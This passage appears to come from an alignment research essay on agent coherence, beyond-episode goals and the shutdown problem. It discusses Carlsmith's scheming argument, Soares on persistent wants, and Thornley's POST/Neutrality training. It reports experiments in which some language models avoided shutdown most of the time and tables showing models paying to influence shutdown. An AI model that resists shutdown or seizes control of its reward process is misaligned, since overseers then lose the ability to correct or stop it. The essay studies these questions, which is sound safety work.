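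| Belief that the pizza is on the left | Open a box now | Smell first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

Information is useful here only if it might change what the agent does, so the smell is worthless in the last row. Even if it points to the right, the left box is still more likely to contain the pizza, so the agent would open the left box anyway.

Gathering information also takes patience. In the second row, smelling first takes an extra step, so it is better only if 0.9γ exceeds 0.8, meaning γ is above about 0.89. A strictly myopic agent never smells the boxes first, however uncertain it is. Gathering information also takes memory. The boxes look the same before and after the agent smells them, so a policy that depends only on what the agent sees now would behave the same way both times. The agent has to store what it learned, either in its belief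 or as a mark on the box.

We might hope to repair the final-state theorem by treating each belief as a state. But an agent rarely arrives at exactly the same belief by two different routes, so the routes would hardly ever meet, and almost every policy would pass the test. The theorem would therefore have to assume that a final belief is worth the average value of the states it covers:

v(b) = Σ b(s) v(s)

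This assumption means the agent cares about the pizza and not about being certain where it is. An agent that valued certainty for its own sake would pay to smell the boxes even if it could never open one.

The assumption also restores the theorem's content. Suppose an agent takes an 80 per cent chance of pizza over a 50 per cent chance in one situation, and a 30 per cent chance over a 60 per cent chance in another. Although the four beliefs are all different, the first choice implies that pizza is worth at least as much as nothing, and the second implies the reverse, so the two must have equal value. A general theorem would have to prove that some policies are inconsistent with every set of unequal values. An observer would also have to know what the agent believes, or at least how reliable it takes its evidence to be.

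### Goals that outlast the training episode

The definitions so far take the agent's goal as given. When developers train a system, training produces the goal, which may extend further into the future than the rewards did. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "incentivized episode" from the period that the model comes to care about. The incentivized episode is the period for which training can directly punish a model if it ignores consequences that fall within it. If developers train a model on month-long tasks, no correction it receives can depend on what happens a year later. If that model wants its company to be dominant in ten years, it has a beyond-episode goal.

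Carlsmith's basic argument against expecting models to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode is that training puts no direct pressure on them to do so. If a model gives up reward within the episode for something later, training penalises it. The exception is a model that seeks reward during training to protect its later goal, because it gives up no reward. The argument applies equally whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year.

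He nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them practises reasoning about distant consequences and predicting them, so it would already have many of the habits that pursuing a long-term goal requires. He also has an intuition that a model trained to pursue goals over a whole month is more likely than one trained on five minutes to extend those goals indefinitely, but he admits that he can't justify it. Simplicity doesn't clearly support the intuition, because "five minutes" isn't clearly a simpler idea than "a month". Longer episodes can be dangerous even without beyond-episode goals, because a model whose only goal is reward within the month can still support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt will increase that reward before the month ends.

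Developers may also try to create long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants a model to maximise its profit over a year can't run enough year-long trials, so it might reward each short piece of work according to whether an evaluator thinks it will raise the year's profit. The model might learn the goal of raising profit or the goal of pleasing the evaluator, and both goals earn about the same reward if the evaluator is accurate and hard to manipulate. But an evaluator who predicts results has less information than one who waits for them, and may not notice, for example, that a profitable plan will also do a lot of harm. Carlsmith therefore thinks this method increases the risk of producing the wrong long-term goal. MONA's far-sighted approval works similarly, so a MONA agent might still develop long-term goals even though it gets no credit for later rewards.

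Coherence does not determine which of these possibilities is true. Two models can both be coherent and behave identically throughout training, even if one has goals about outcomes over a month and the other over a century. A theorem that distinguished them would have to be about learning, and would have to assume which of the goals that fit the training a model is likely to acquire.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proposed the assumption that all reward functions that lead to optimal behaviour in training are equally likely. They consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut itself down or move to a state to which it can keep returning. If γ is high enough, swapping the rewards of these two states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that favours staying active. With more states to which the agent can keep returning, more such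 swaps are possible, and the agent is less likely to choose shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and it matters little how many other things they could do with it. Trained models likewise learn general features such as theft and apply them in new cases. This is a good reason to doubt equal likelihood, but it doesn't show how far into the future a model's learned goals will extend. The result also depends on a high γ, so it assumes a patient agent without explaining how training would produce one.

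### Long tasks and persistent wants

Nate Soares has argued that a system capable of long tasks will also want things. When he wrote, AI systems still did badly at large engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and he claimed that these were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means only that a system's behaviour brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

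Soares argues that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan for a long research project in advance, because each surprising result would need its own branch. A system that finishes such a project must keep making new plans that lead to the same target. If it changed targets whenever something went wrong, it would rarely reach the one it started with. Soares adds that the target needn't be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good food and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that has become good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

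Critics replied that this conflates two kinds of wanting. A system that is good at answering "Which action would most increase X?" can answer the same question about Y. It overcomes obstacles to whatever its user asks for, and the user can change what it "wants" by changing the instructions. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't change so easily. One defender accepted the distinction but preferred to say that long tasks do require wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question.

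Another critic described a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the system's work by how much it seems to help. The system might then aim only at good ratings, while the person supplies the long-term direction. As with MONA, it is unclear whether such a system could compete with one trained on the final results. The same critic compared such systems to companies, which achieve long-term aims through employees who may not share them. Someone objected that the employees' managers would still want those aims.

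Soares's argument is persuasive about persistence within a task. In the terms of the final-state theorem, a system that reaches the library from every room behaves as if it ranks the library first. To support his further conclusion, a theorem would have to show that success at many different long tasks requires keeping one ranking across all of them. A system that goes to the library or the hall as instructed is a counterexample, unless the theorem also assumes that something stops users from changing the system's instructions. An experimenter could test directly whether a system resists having its instructions changed.

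### Caring about how long one runs

If a longer run gives an agent more time to pursue its goal, it may try to prevent shutdown even if it places no value on running itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a claim that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the reward in each state is an independent random draw from the same range, shutdown is the best state only one time in ten. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so this result applies to most possible goals, not specifically to the goals that training produces.

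Experiments have given mixed evidence. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the avoidance disappeared. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the problems and had no independent goal of continuing to run.

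Thornley's proposal is to separate the two in the agent's preferences. He would train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
2. It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

Here "preference" describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. POST agents therefore have incomplete preferences, and they won't prefer a long run to a short run however many extra coins the long run contains.

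Outside simple environments, an agent can't choose exactly how long it will run. It can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent will then satisfy a condition he calls Neutrality. Let X and Y be two lotteries that give some chance to all the same lengths. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each possible length, and likes it more given at least one of them, it always chooses X. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can spend effort on resisting shutdown:

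| | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, whereas a neutral agent allows it because doing so gives it more paperclips however long the run turns out to be. The step from POST to Neutrality needs a further assumption, which Thornley illustrates with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel.

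Neutrality rules out resisting only if allowing shutdown is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at one or more of them. It doesn't stop an agent from building its factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best place for it. Nor does it settle the case in which successful resistance would show the agent how powerful it is, so that it expects 10 paperclips from resisting and surviving. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

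Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where l runs over the possible lengths and u(X | l) is the utility of X given length l. If utility is the number of paperclips, resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley expects such cases to matter little, partly because resisting with very little effort and surviving would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that reasoned this way would resist too feebly to succeed.

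To train POST agents, researchers place an agent in the same environment many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, a counts how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds. In the third, a short run multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a long run multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in either.

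*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) first showed that this works for very simple agents on a grid. The latest version extends the result to neural networks on grids they had not seen, and to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. On the grids, the agents collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for agents with ordinary training. The researchers think random choice kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

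The language models were trained on questions in which the model simply chose a short or a long run, then tested on 500 questions about probabilities. In one test question, a model is drafting a speech and will probably have to stop early. It can make a longer run more likely by giving up one point of quality, which it loses however long the run turns out to be. In the example given, this raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would make the trade.

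| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This training included no questions about probabilities, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads towards Neutrality. But Neutrality requires an agent never to accept a lower score in order to influence shutdown, and the models still did so with a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. In control questions, the Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may simply have learned to avoid influencing shutdown. All the questions were multiple choice, and neither model had to carry out a long plan or face a real shutdown.

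Thorstad's main objection is that POST agents can lose an unlimited amount of performance. He compares them to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does as well as possible for each run length but ignores its influence on the length. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2, and pressing a button extends the run so that the agent can reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4, while a POST agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 400, the ordinary agent gets 400 and the POST agent averages 201.

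Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the usual meaning of the word, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length. Thornley answers that agents in the wider world will face lotteries and will be neutral, not random. They will work as people might if they were certain they couldn't affect when they die. This removes the coin toss, but a neutral agent still won't give anything up for a longer run, however much it could achieve in one. The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs and give it more time when the work is worth it. The loss is harder to avoid if the agent has to keep itself running. If an empty battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't make a detour to recharge, although its owner would want it to.

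Even so, the agents on the grids plan several moves ahead to reach the best coin for whichever run length they choose, and show no consistent preference for the longer run. Looking ahead within a run therefore doesn't require an agent to want the run to last. A theorem connecting looking ahead with wanting the run to last would have to assume complete preferences, as Thornley's 2024 theorem on shutdown does. That theorem shows that, given several other conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed.
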